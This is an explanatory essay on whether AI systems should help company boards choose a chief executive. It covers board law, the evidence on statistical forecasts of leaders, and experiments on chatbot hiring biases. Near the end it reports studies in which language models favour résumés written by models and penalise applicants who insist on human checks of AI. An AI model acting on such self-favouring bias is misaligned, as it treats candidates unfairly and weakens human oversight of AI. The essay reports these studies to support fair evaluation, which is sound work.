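# Should AI systems such as ChatGPT have a role in choosing a chief executive?

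## How a chief executive is chosen and where an AI system could enter

The chief executive is a company's most senior manager. In most large companies, the board of directors appoints the chief executive, oversees their work and dismisses them if they do badly. Directors have long taken advice on the choice from search firms, lawyers and the departing chief executive. Since late 2022 they have also been able to ask ChatGPT and other chatbots, which let people converse with a large language model (an AI system trained on text to produce written replies to text). "AI system" is a broader term for any software that produces predictions, recommendations, text or decisions, including older statistical models that score people from a table of data. Whether such software should have a role depends a good deal on which part of the choice it would be used for and what the directors do with the output.

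### Who decides

Shareholders elect the directors, and the directors choose the chief executive. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. The state's *General Corporation Law* places a company's business under the direction of its board, and every director must be a natural person. The board normally acts by a majority of the directors present at a meeting. The statute leaves the method of choosing officers to the company's bylaws or the board. In practice the board chooses the chief executive, and Delaware's guide to its company law lists hiring and firing executive officers among the board's business decisions.

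That classification matters because of the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors decided in good faith and on an informed basis. Directors are therefore not liable merely because an appointment turns out badly. To qualify for this protection, according to the guide, they must critically review what management gives them.

Shareholders who dislike the choice of chief executive can try to remove directors. Holders of a majority of the shares can usually do so with or without cause, but companies whose directors serve staggered terms can require cause.

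Other countries divide the work similarly. The corporate governance principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, were revised in 2023 and make the board responsible for selecting the chief executive and replacing that person when necessary. In countries that split the board in two, the supervisory board generally appoints the managers. Britain's governance code gives non-executive directors, who hold no management job, a prime role in appointing and removing executive directors, according to a comparison of the code's 2018 and 2024 versions by the law firm White & Case (2024). British shareholders also vote each year on every director, including a chief executive who sits on the board, but only after the board has made its choice.

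A small group of directors usually prepares the decision for the full board. Textbooks give this work to the nominating committee, which prepares appointments, but practice varies. The New York Stock Exchange requires most listed companies to have a nominating committee of independent directors only, though the minimum duties in its *Listed Company Manual* concern the search for new directors, not chief executives. *How Do Boards Organize Themselves for CEO Succession Planning?* (Stamoulis, 2025) draws on a survey of more than 1,000 directors by the search firm Russell Reynolds Associates. Among those who had been through a succession, 25% said the head of the nominating committee led the work, and another 25% named the board's chair or lead independent director. A fifth had handled it as a full board, and 17% had set up a special committee. An AI system could therefore enter through any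 of several small groups, under whatever rules that group sets, before the full board sees anything.

The sitting chief executive also has a limited role, which McShane and Pye (2026), in *Gaining Decision Leverage with CEO Progression*, describe as helping the board understand the internal candidates without choosing among them. They also report that only 44% of boards believe their process will yield a successful candidate. Both work at Russell Reynolds, which sells advice on succession and so has a reason to publicise such doubts. Still, boards that doubt their process are an obvious market for a new tool.

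### From criteria to dismissal

Choosing a chief executive starts with deciding what the company will need from its leader over the next several years. McShane and Pye complain that boards too often describe the kind of leader who succeeded in the past. Current fashions also influence the criteria. In *The Succession Challenge Nobody Is Talking About*, Sharp and McFetridge urge boards to look for fluency in AI alongside financial and operating skill. A chatbot could draft a profile from the company's strategy papers, or review a draft and mark the requirements that merely describe the incumbent. The profile governs every later step, so a requirement included by mistake can exclude a strong candidate before anyone discusses them.

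The company then draws up a list of candidates, often with a search firm's help, and AI systems have made the clearest difference so far at this stage. In The Next Web's *AI is transforming how companies find their next CEO*, recruiters estimate that AI has sped up roughly half of their work. When Waterstone Human Capital was looking for someone to run a jewellery company's high-tech manufacturing, its software pointed to the dental technology industry, which uses similar precision machinery to make crowns and veneers. Korn Ferry consultants use AI to find their own forgotten impressions of people in years of old notes. The recruiters are describing their own tools, and none of them measured whether the longer lists led to better appointments.

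Then the board and its advisers gather evidence through interviews, references, formal assessments and the candidate's record. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) counted 168 new chief executives in 2025 in an index of 1,500 American companies, and 116 of them had never run a whole company before. Boards therefore often have to infer how someone will do the job from how they did a different one. An AI system could transcribe the interviews, check a candidate's claims against public filings and suggest what to ask next. Waterstone's tool already proposes questions and exercises for finalists, but the firm's staff assess the candidates. Umesh Ramakrishnan of the search firm Kingsley Gate told The Next Web that only a person can sit with a candidate at dinner and notice what matters. He may be right, but it is unclear how much a dinner reveals about the next eight years,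 and recruiters have a financial interest in the value of that kind of observation because they charge for it.

The board then compares the finalists. Directors in Stamoulis's survey had typically considered one internal candidate and two external ones at this stage. Comparing them fairly is difficult because the directors may have watched the insider for years and met the outsiders only a few times. An AI system could assess the evidence on each finalist against the same criteria and show where it is thin, produce a forecast for each, or make the best case for the person the board is inclined to reject.

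An AI system could take part in the board's vote only if the company counted its output as a vote or the directors agreed beforehand to follow it. Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, so an AI system could not formally hold a board seat there.

Review begins when the new chief executive takes office and continues until they leave. At companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, a committee of independent directors must evaluate the chief executive's performance against set goals when it decides their pay. Spencer Stuart found that chief executives who left S&P 1500 companies in 2025 had served 8.5 years on average and that 37% left within their first five years, though not all of those departures were dismissals. An AI system could track results against the criteria the board wrote at the start, which directors may have partly forgotten by the third year. It could also recommend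 dismissal, which is as serious a decision for a board as the appointment.

### A ladder of roles

At each of these steps an AI system can do more or less. Six roles, in rising order of influence, cover the possibilities.

| Role | What the AI system does | What the directors still do |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Finds, transcribes, sorts and summarises material | All of the judging |
| Analyst | Produces new information, such as a forecast or a score against the board's criteria | Decide how much weight it deserves |
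| Critic | Argues against a candidate, a criterion or the board's reasoning | Answer the objection or change course |
| Recommender | Names the candidate to appoint | Accept or reject the name after their own review |
| Voter | Casts a vote that counts alongside the directors' votes | Cast the other votes |
| Sole decider | Settles the appointment | Carry it out |

Clerk, analyst, critic and recommender are advisory roles, in which the software supplies information, criticism or a recommendation and people decide. Voter and sole decider are deciding roles. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that boards already use AI in their general work, often without a formal policy, to summarise papers (a clerk's job) and to challenge management (a critic's job).

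A system's place on the ladder depends on how people use its output as well as on what the software does. If a chatbot names a candidate and the directors approve the name without reading the file, the chatbot has made the decision, even though its formal role was recommender. The same can happen earlier and less visibly. If a search firm's software cuts 400 names to 20 and nobody looks at the other 380, it has acted as sole decider for those 380 people, however carefully the board debates the remaining 20.

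A single vote can also have more influence than it seems to. Suppose eight directors and an AI system vote to choose between two finalists. The AI system's vote decides the result whenever the directors split evenly. If each director were equally likely to back either finalist, independently of the others, that would happen in 70 of the 256 possible patterns of votes, or about 27% of the time. Directors who talk to each other before voting will tie less often, but their ties will be over the hardest choices, which the AI system would then decide.

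### Where the suggestion came from

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the governance magazine Board Agenda asked the chatbot whether an AI system could serve on a board. ChatGPT answered that there was "no clear consensus". That was wrong for Delaware companies, because state law requires directors to be natural persons. The magazine thought legal cover for a machine making board decisions was unlikely to arrive soon, but that directors might one day have to use AI as a source of information.

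Later that year, Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, wrote on X that most of a chief executive's job was "very automatable", apart from occasional key decisions. Williams (2023), in *Emmett Shear, OpenAI's 3rd chief executive in 3 days*, dates the posts to the day before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Shear became OpenAI's interim chief executive within days, so he wrote the posts before he held that job. His list of automatable tasks included identifying talent, which is relevant to appointments.

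Altman, by then back in charge, went further in a conversation recorded in October 2025. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Cowen (2025) asked him how to rebuild an organisation around a future model. Altman replied that it would be to his shame if OpenAI did not become the first big company with an AI chief executive. He thought the day would clearly come when software could run OpenAI much better than he does, and he worked back from it as a thought experiment for designing the company. He expected people to keep trusting other people more than AI, even where that was irrational.

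Shear and Altman were both talking about being a chief executive, and arguments about doing that job apply only partly to choosing who does it. The Business Times' *Will companies ever be run by an AI CEO?*, by two professors of organisation and business, argues that software cannot lead because it can only imitate empathy and ethical judgment. Even if that is true, a selector does not have to inspire a workforce, and a system that cannot lead might still be good at recognising people who can.

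The case for letting AI run a company applies just as poorly to letting it choose the chief executive. A chief executive makes many decisions a week and learns the result of some of them quickly, so a company could test software on small ones first. A board, however, may appoint one chief executive in eight years and never learn how the runner-up would have done. Running a division well would be little evidence that software could choose leaders well. The AI's authority would also differ, because directors could dismiss an AI chief executive, but an AI system that chose the chief executive would be exercising the directors' own power.

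### Chatbots and statistical models

Two quite different kinds of AI system could produce a verdict on a candidate, and their outputs are easy to confuse.

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, it receives enormous amounts of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training program adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers then train the model further on sample answers, ratings of its replies, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. When a director types a question, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Many models write out lengthy working before they answer, and chatbots can also search the web and read uploaded files.

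If the director uploads three CVs and asks who would make the best chief executive, the reply depends on the CVs, the wording of the question and patterns in the model's training text about leaders, such as biographies, business journalism and consultants' essays. These texts record what people wrote about chief executives, often after the share price had influenced their opinions. The Business Times article describes AI as built to produce high-probability outputs from patterns in data. For a large language model, those outputs are text, and a recommendation can be highly probable as text even when the appointment is not likely to succeed. The reply may still be useful, for example if it points out a contradiction between a CV and a reference that the directors missed. But the model usually selects tokens partly by chance, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer.

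A statistical model fitted to careers and company results starts from a table. Each row is a past chief executive. The columns hold facts known on the day of appointment, and a final column holds the outcome, for instance the company's share return over the next three years minus the average for its industry. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

predicted outcome = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (1 if promoted from inside, 0 if not) + *b*₂ × (years spent running a division) + *b*₃ × (age)

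The analyst fits the model by finding the values of *b* that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual outcomes, then tests the formula on chief executives left out of the fitting. That test is the method's great advantage, because it gives the board a measured error to consider alongside the forecast. The formula also produces the same number every time it is given the same facts. However, it ignores anything that has no column in the table, such as a reference letter or a looming lawsuit. Somebody also has to choose which outcome goes in the last column, and that choice still depends on the board's criteria. A formula fitted to three-year returns may favour different people from one fitted to length of tenure.

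The two can work together. A chatbot with suitable data can write and run the program that fits such a formula, then explain the result in ordinary prose. But a chatbot can also state "a 72% chance of success" without calculating it from any data, and the two answers may look the same.

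## Whether data can predict who will lead well

The best argument for using software to choose leaders dates from 1954, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions about people with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did as well or better. Researchers in many fields have since repeated the comparison with much the same result. A board choosing among four finalists therefore has to consider that a weighted sum might rank them more accurately than its directors' impressions.

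### Formulas against experts

The evidence closest to hiring is *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), which pooled 17 studies of employees and students. Each study compared two ways of making predictions from information such as test scores and interview ratings. A formula applied the same rule to every applicant's scores, while experts, alone or in a group, formed an overall view of each person. The studies then correlated the predictions with later results. A correlation, written *r*, is 0 when predictions have no straight-line relation to results and 1 when they match them perfectly.

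| Outcome predicted | *r* for the formula | *r* for the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and the organisations, and many had more information about the applicants than the formula used. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for formulas that fit one sample too closely, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not outperform it on any outcome.

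Experts' main weakness seems to be inconsistency. An expert may give past achievements a lot of weight for one candidate and little for the next, and such adjustments usually make predictions less accurate. If researchers fit a formula to an expert's past judgements, the formula tends to predict better than the expert does. As the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979, a weighted sum still predicts well when its weights are somewhat wrong, provided each factor correctly counts for or against the candidate.

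A board with four finalists and no database can still weight its criteria. Kuncel and colleagues suggest taking the weights from published research or averaging the opinions of several experts. Without an AI system, directors could agree on the weights before the interviews, score each finalist separately on each criterion and add up the weighted scores.

However, these studies cover ordinary hiring, promotion and university admission, where many people do comparable work and someone can rate them on a common scale. Even there, single predictors are often weak. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) found an average observed correlation of 0.16 between cognitive ability and job performance, across 153 samples and 40,740 people. Expecting a much higher figure for chief executives would require good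 evidence.

### A test on company directors

The closest large test of software for choosing chief executives is a study of directors. Erel, Stern and colleagues (2021), in *Selecting Directors Using Machine Learning*, identified 41,015 appointments of independent directors at large American listed companies between 2000 and 2014, and had voting results for 24,054 of them. They trained several models on the appointments made up to 2011, using only facts a nominating committee could have known at the time, and then tested the models on 5,578 appointments from 2012 to 2014.

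The models predicted how shareholders would vote when the new director came up for re-election. For each director, the researchers took the share of votes in favour, subtracted the average for all the directors standing at that company (the slate), and averaged the result over the first three years. Shareholders re-elect almost everyone, with average support of about 95%, so the differences are small. In one model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, directors in the lowest 1% of forecasts received 3.1 percentage points less support than their slate's average, while those in the highest 1% received 1.2 points more.

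An ordinary least-squares formula, built from variables that earlier studies had used, could not tell the two groups apart. The lasso is also a weighted sum and was among the models that did well, so the formula's failure does not show that weighted sums are too crude for the task. The lasso's fitting procedure shrinks its weights and sets many of them to zero, which makes it less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

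Even if a model accurately predicts how appointed directors will perform, the companies that appointed them may have had no better candidates. Nobody can observe how a rejected candidate would have performed, which computer scientists call the selective labels problem. Erel and colleagues worked around it by looking at people who joined the board of a smaller company within 100 miles at about the same time. These people were willing to serve as directors, and there were on average 147 of them for each appointment. The votes they received at the smaller company stood in for the votes they would have received at the larger one. Compared with these alternatives, directors in the bottom tenth of forecasts ranked at the 23rd percentile and those in the top tenth at the 80th. One version of the test widened the gap by comparing directors with poor forecasts against the most promising alternatives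 and directors with good forecasts against the least promising, but directors with good forecasts also ranked higher when both groups were compared with the whole pool.

Compared with the people the model rated higher, the directors who had poor forecasts and then did poorly were more likely to be men, had larger professional networks and had sat on more boards. Companies with weak governance appointed them more often, including companies where much of the board had joined after the chief executive took office. If the same pattern holds for choosing chief executives, the boards that would gain most from an independent forecast may be the least inclined to ask for one.

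It is less clear that votes measure how well a director does the job. Sitting on the committee that sets executives' pay lowered a director's forecast vote and sitting on the audit committee raised it, which may reflect shareholders' anger over pay more than the directors themselves. Votes also partly follow advisory firms' recommendations, although the results held up in companies where large institutions, which rely less on those firms, owned more of the shares.

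Two other outcomes suggest that the forecasts measure more than popularity. Share prices fell 1.94% on average around the appointment of directors in the bottom tenth of forecasts and rose 0.75% for those in the top tenth. A separate model predicted which directors would leave within two years. Fewer than 2% of the lowest-risk tenth left, compared with 43% of the highest-risk tenth. This is good evidence that public data contain information boards neglect. Erel and colleagues recommend the method as an aid to human judgement, partly because a model can miss things such as specialised knowledge of an industry.

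### Traits of chief executives

Researchers who study chief executives have far fewer people to work with. *Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?* (Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen, 2012) covers 316 people whom private equity investors were considering as chief executives between 2000 and 2006. Some investors were buying established companies (buyouts) and others were backing young ones (venture capital). The assessment firm ghSMART interviewed each candidate for four hours and graded them on 30 characteristics, such as persistence and listening skills.

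Two dimensions explained most of the variation in grades. One was general ability, since people with high grades on some characteristics tended to have high grades on the rest. The other contrasted interpersonal skills with execution, meaning speed, persistence and getting things done. The companies hired or kept 224 of the candidates, and the researchers then tried to find out who had succeeded. The investors assessed only 81 of them. Public information raised the number assessed to 126, and a looser measure that counted press coverage raised it to 208.

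In buyouts, candidates with higher general ability did better. Scoring one standard deviation (a measure of spread) higher went with a chance of success about 28 percentage points higher. At a given level of general ability, execution skills helped more than interpersonal ones. Of the chief executives with top ratings for efficiency, 93% succeeded, against 50% of the others. These differences are large, but the investors' verdicts covered only about 32 buyout chief executives, and the relationships found in this sample were not tested as forecasts on new cases. In venture capital the relationships were weaker and sometimes ran the other way. Kaplan and colleagues also say they cannot formally rule out that better companies attracted people with higher ratings.

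Investors' hiring decisions depended about equally on execution and interpersonal skills, while success depended more on execution. *Top Executives Characteristics and Circumstance* (2011), which used 2,603 assessments, found that candidates with more general ability and better interpersonal skills were more likely to be hired. These results suggest that selectors may give too much weight to how personable a candidate is in an interview, whereas a formula would at least give that trait the same weight for every candidate.

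The larger study also tested its factors on later careers and found that they helped predict who would become a chief executive. This is different from predicting who will do the job well, because a model trained on past appointments learns what boards tend to choose, including their mistakes. *Predicting CEO turnover using Machine Learning* has a similar limitation. It tries to predict when boards will force a chief executive out, but a dismissal partly reflects how patient the board is. Forced departures are also so rare that a model could be right nearly all the time by never predicting one.

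Search firms make stronger claims. Korn Ferry's *Stacking the CEO Odds* draws on 111 listed companies and says that rigorous assessment can help predict a chief executive's financial results. Korn Ferry sells the assessments, so a board should ask to see how accurate its forecasts were for people who were not in the original data.

### How much a chief executive changes the result

Even a perfect measure of talent would predict company results poorly if the results depended mostly on other things. Pasmore points out in *Why is it so Hard to Predict CEO Performance?* that in industries such as utilities, regulators and investors who expect a steady return leave a chief executive little room to make a difference. Luck matters in every industry, and it is easy to mistake for skill. Suppose 1,000 chief executives each serve five years, and every year's result is a random draw. Some will average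 better results than others by chance, and a standard analysis would attribute about a fifth of the variation in results to the person in charge.

Researchers disagree about how much chief executives affect company performance once chance is taken into account. *Replication Study of "The Use of Variance Decomposition"* revisits Fitza (2014), which found that their effects were minimal after accounting for randomness. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* (Shimao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether information about the chief executive improves forecasts of performance based on facts about the firm. It used 20 years of data on 1,245 firms and 1,779 chief executives. Adding the information made no substantial difference on cases the models had not seen, and this result held across close to 100 alternative models.

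One reply is that the tables of data leave out what matters. *Do CEO Traits Matter?* (Nwafor, Nwafor and colleagues, 2025), for example, examines age, tenure, gender, founder status and whether the person came from inside the company. A board can learn little from these facts about how someone works, and it cannot know a candidate's eventual tenure. *Contextualized CEO Effect* instead uses a neural network to analyse chief executives' biographies and descriptions of their firms. Using this text raised the share of variation in performance that the model could predict in new cases by 3.54 percentage points. The gain was larger in uncertain times and in heavily regulated industries. The result for regulated industries seems hard to reconcile with Pasmore's example of utilities, though the leader of a regulated company may have little room to do well but plenty of room to do badly.

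A gain of 3.54 points is small but not negligible. If all of it reflected the person, it would correspond to a correlation of about 0.19, the square root of 0.0354. But some of it may come from the descriptions of the firms, so the true figure for choosing between people could be lower.

All 1,779 chief executives had already passed a board's selection, so the null result does not show that boards could appoint anyone. If boards reject the people who would do real damage, those who remain may perform similarly even though the job is demanding. The finding mainly weakens the claim that a tool can separate one credible finalist from another using public facts.

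### Few cases, no feedback and a changing job

A model of chief executives would also have little training data. The 1,500 companies in Spencer Stuart's index appointed 168 new chief executives in 2025. At that rate, they would produce about 2,500 cases in 15 years, roughly a tenth of the number with voting records in the study of directors. Those cases would include companies as different as banks and biotechnology firms, and the recent ones would not yet have outcomes.

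The selective labels problem is also worse here. Many losing finalists never become chief executives, and if one later runs another company, its results depend on a different market and workforce. The 92 candidates in Kaplan and colleagues' sample who did not get or keep the job have no outcome in the data. So nobody can check whether the model or the board wrongly turned down a good candidate.

Experience does not seem to help directors choose a chief executive. ITPro's *How to pick your next CEO* reports a study of 1,345 chief executives appointed at 900 large American companies between 1990 and 2020. Directors who had taken part in more such appointments generally did not select better performers and may have done slightly worse. This may be because people improve at a task when they see the results of their choices, whereas a director sees only how the chosen candidate performed, years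 later and partly because of luck. The finding weakens the case for leaving the choice to experienced directors, but it does not show that software would do better.

Finally, predictions from past data are reliable only if the future resembles the past. Kuncel and colleagues answer that the main parts of a manager's job have stayed stable for decades. They add that a formula still works when the importance of its factors changes, unless a factor that predicted success starts to predict failure, which they say nobody has observed. Kaplan and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt this for chief executives. Living up to commitments regardless of personal sacrifice was associated with success in buyouts, but with failure in venture capital on two of the three measures. Although this compares kinds of company rather than decades, a company can change from one kind to another during a chief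 executive's tenure. The test on directors gives little reassurance, because it looked at most three years beyond its training data. Candidates would also start to adapt their careers to any formula that boards widely used.

### What a weak forecast is worth

A weak forecast can still be worth having when the stakes are high. The expected gain from appointing the finalist with the best forecast, compared with picking one at random, is:

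expected gain = *r* × E(max of *n*) × SD

Here *r* is the correlation between forecast and performance among the finalists, *n* is the number of finalists, and SD is the standard deviation of the company's results under different finalists. E(max of *n*) is how far the highest of *n* forecasts lies above the mean on average, in standard deviations, which is about 1.03 for four finalists. Only the fraction *r* of that lead carries over into performance, because the highest forecast is partly due to luck.

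With *r* = 0.2, the gain is 0.2 × 1.03 = 0.21 SD. With *r* = 0.4, it is 0.41 SD. Suppose, for illustration, that the company's annual return would vary with the finalist chosen, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. A forecast with *r* = 0.2 would then add about one point a year, or $100 million for a company worth $10 billion, which is far more than the software would cost. But the board would still often be wrong. With two finalists and *r* = 0.2, it would pick the better one about 56% of the time.

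The calculation assumes that the finalists are independent draws from one pool, that forecasts and performance follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, that performance rises in a straight line with the forecast, and that the finalist with the highest forecast accepts the job. The value of *r* must be estimated from people like these finalists, using the outcome the board cares about, though which outcome a company should want is a separate question.

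The same formula applies to the directors. If their own ranking has an *r* of 0.3, they gain 0.31 SD over a random pick, and replacing their judgement with software at 0.2 would lose 0.10 SD. If theirs is 0.1, the switch would gain 0.10 SD. So the board needs to know whether a tool beats the directors' judgement or improves it, and a seller's claim that the tool beats chance doesn't show either. Nobody has a reliable figure for boards, and the experts' 0.28 in ordinary hiring is at best a guess at it.

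Combining the directors' ranking with the software's may predict performance better than either alone. If the two rankings were uncorrelated, and one had an *r* of 0.3 and the other 0.2, their best weighted average would have an *r* of √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36, worth 0.37 SD. In practice the rankings would overlap, since both would reflect the same CVs, and the gain would usually be smaller. Kuncel and colleagues' results also suggest that directors should combine the rankings with fixed weights instead of adjusting their impressions after seeing the software's forecast.

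Preselection makes all these figures smaller. By the time a board meets its finalists, the search firm has removed most people with weak records, so the survivors look alike on the very facts a model uses. Suppose a forecast has an *r* of 0.4 across everyone who might be considered, and screening on that forecast halves its spread among the finalists. The standard correction is:

*r* among finalists = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

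where *u* is the remaining fraction of the spread, here 0.5. The correlation falls to 0.21, and the gain from choosing among four people falls by half. It can fall further if candidates with thin records reached the shortlist because of some strength that the model does not measure. Directors' judgement suffers in the same way to the extent that they look at the same facts.

A forecast is therefore more useful early, when the list is long and varied. With 100 candidates, E(max) is about 2.51, so even an *r* of 0.2 would give an expected gain of 0.50 SD if the board could appoint the top-ranked candidate.

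## How a chatbot judges candidates

Few boards have a statistical formula for choosing a chief executive, but any director can upload the finalists' files to a chatbot and ask who should lead. The chatbot will usually name someone and give plausible reasons. Most of the relevant experiments show which irrelevant details can change its answer, but they use ordinary job applications, so they cannot show whether it would pick good chief executives.

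### From the files to an answer

Before the model starts to answer, the chatbot's software combines the developer's standing instructions, the candidates' files, the director's question and sometimes notes saved from the director's earlier conversations into one long text. One candidate's file has to come first. If the files are very long, some products give the model only the passages that seem to match the question, so a warning on page 90 of a background report may never reach it.

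The model's training also affects the reply. If a candidate has run a well-known company, the training text may include years of press coverage, and the reply can reflect that person's reputation even where the file doesn't mention it. The same text will contain almost nothing about an internal candidate who runs a division. Web search does little to correct this imbalance, because it mostly finds more articles about the well-known candidate. The directors usually have the opposite problem, because they know the internal candidate best.

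Some of the best evidence about a candidate is unwritten. A former colleague may tell a director in confidence that the candidate hid bad news from the board. Directors also see how a finalist reacts to a hostile question. The chatbot has none of this evidence unless someone types it in, and then it has only that person's summary. If directors keep a confidential reference out of the chatbot, as they often should, the ranking will not reflect it.

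The wording of the question also matters. "Who should lead?" leaves the criteria open, so the model supplies its own. "Who would cut costs fastest?" and "Who would keep the engineers from leaving?" may produce different names from the same files. "Why is Patel the strongest candidate?" assumes the answer. Even the order of adjectives can matter. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) gave models two candidates with identical qualities listed in a different order. ChatGPT tended to pick the one whose good qualities came first, and Gemini split evenly. Claude gave the best answer available, refusing every time to choose because the candidates were the same.

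The model generates its reasons the same way it generates the candidate's name, one token at a time. The reasons are useful when they point to facts in the file that a director can check, but they are not a reliable record of how the model arrived at its choice.

### Order, names and writing style

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on pairs of closely matched CVs for jobs in 70 professions. The models explained at length which candidate was better qualified, but they chose the one listed first 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 leaned significantly that way. Being listed first is not a qualification, so the written reasons cannot fully explain those choices. Order would probably matter less if one candidate were clearly stronger, but a board's finalists are often closely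 matched.

The effect of order varies widely. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment in which five models chose between pairs of descriptions of products, research papers and films. In the 27 runs from January 2025 that recorded positions, order alone determined the choice for between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. In one run GPT-3.5 chose the second text nine times in ten, while in another Llama 3.1 70B chose the first 92% of the time. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' choices shift further towards the top of a list as it gets longer. This is a drawback for a board, because a forecast is most useful when the list of candidates is long.

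People are also swayed by the order of their options. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people choosing songs from a list of 48 showed a stronger position bias than AI agents did. Directors can't repeat their first meeting with the finalists, but a chatbot's user can repeat the question with the candidates in a new random order. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes this remedy as substantially improving rankings.

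Candidates' names also affect the result. When Rozado swapped male and female first names between the CVs, all 22 models favoured the female names, choosing them 56.9% of the time. The gap was negligible when the models scored one CV at a time, and it disappeared with neutral labels that alternated between the sexes. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a similar preference with identical Japanese résumés. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 gave women higher scores, while Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant difference.

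The direction of bias can change from one version of a model to the next. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to advance applicants for entry-level jobs, using pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. Every later model showed either no significant racial gap or a preference for Black-sounding names, which reached 3.01 points in Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no detectable racial or gender gap. A board may therefore learn little about its current model from an audit of last year's.

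Averages can also hide large differences in particular cases. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit from November, Nvidia's Nemotron gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names. This is a single example, but a seven-point difference could easily reorder a shortlist. Removing names is a reasonable precaution with ordinary applicants, but it would help less with prospective chief executives, whose careers usually identify them.

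Models also favour text written by models. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common and had seven models produce alternative versions. When the models evaluated the résumés, most favoured their own versions over the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The bias was strongest in GPT-4o, at over 80% on the researchers' measure. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. This gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

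It is less clear that a model favours its own writing over that of other models. In the data Żatuchin re-analysed, every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time. The extra preference for a model's own text was about two percentage points, which could have been chance. The test would almost certainly have detected a ten-point preference. In Xu and colleagues' comparisons between models, DeepSeek-V3 favoured the résumés it had written, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had no consistent preference.

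This could distort a succession without anyone intending it. A search firm might use AI to polish the outsiders' profiles while the company's personnel staff write the insider's themselves. The simplest precaution is to have one person put every profile into the same format and style. Xu and colleagues reduced the bias by 17% to 63%, either by telling the model to ignore who or what wrote a résumé or by combining its assessment with those of smaller models.

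### Favouritism towards people who trust AI

A candidate's file will probably mention their plans for AI, and these may affect the chatbot's verdict more than the board would want. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reward applicants for trusting AI, regardless of their qualifications. They started with 2,484 real résumés in 24 job categories and kept 566 that had a suitable self-introduction and did not mention AI. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each introduction in four ways without changing the facts. The four versions presented the applicant as an enthusiast who trusted AI, a sceptic who knew AI well but insisted on human checks, a neutral user who treated it as an ordinary tool, and a generalist who never mentioned it.

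Seven models compared versions of the same résumé two at a time, in both orders. The score is wins minus losses as a percentage of all comparisons, so 0 means no preference. Without ties, a score of 81 would mean the first version won about 90% of the time. The last column gives the result when the enthusiast and the sceptic were different people.

| Model | Enthusiast v. neutral | Enthusiast v. generalist | Enthusiast v. sceptic | Enthusiast v. sceptic, different people |
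|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15 | 55 | 51 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 81 | 81 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 34 | 55 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −34 | 51 | 56 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3 | 17 | 42 | 19 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −2 | 33 | 45 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 16 | 60 | 53 | 4 |

All seven models preferred the enthusiast to the sceptic by a wide margin. Enthusiasm was not always an advantage, since Gemini 3 Flash preferred the neutral user. The penalty for caution was more consistent, with even the generalist beating the sceptic in every model, by scores ranging from 6 in Claude 3 Haiku to 62 in Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Yet the sceptics' introductions were professional and constructive, and stressed verification and accountability, which many boards would want in a chief executive. With GPT-4o the pattern extended to jobs such as chef, where knowledge of AI hardly matters.

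The effect was much smaller when the candidates were different people. Mao and colleagues paired candidates from the same job category and ran each comparison twice, swapping the attitudes. GPT-4o's preference for the enthusiast fell from 81 to 6, because the same person usually won with either attitude. This favouritism would therefore seldom make a weak candidate win, though it could decide between closely matched ones. Finalists for chief executive are different people but often similarly strong, so their case probably falls between the two designs.

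A preference for AI enthusiasts can be fair. Mao and colleagues accept that a positive attitude to AI may signal adaptability, and some advisers tell boards to look for fluency in AI. But a board that wants this preference should make it a criterion and decide how much it counts, because otherwise the model may apply it without anyone knowing.

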